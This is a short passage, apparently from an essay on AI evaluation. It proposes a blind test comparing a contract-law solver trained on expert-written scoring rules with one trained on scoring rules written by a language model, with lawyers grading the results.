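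A better test would train two copies of a solver on the same assignments in a field such as contract law. Experts would write the scoring rules for one copy, and a language model would write them for the other. Lawyers would then grade both copies' work on new assignments without knowing which copy produced it. If the grades were equally good, the case for relying on experts to define success would be much weaker, though people would still have done the final grading.
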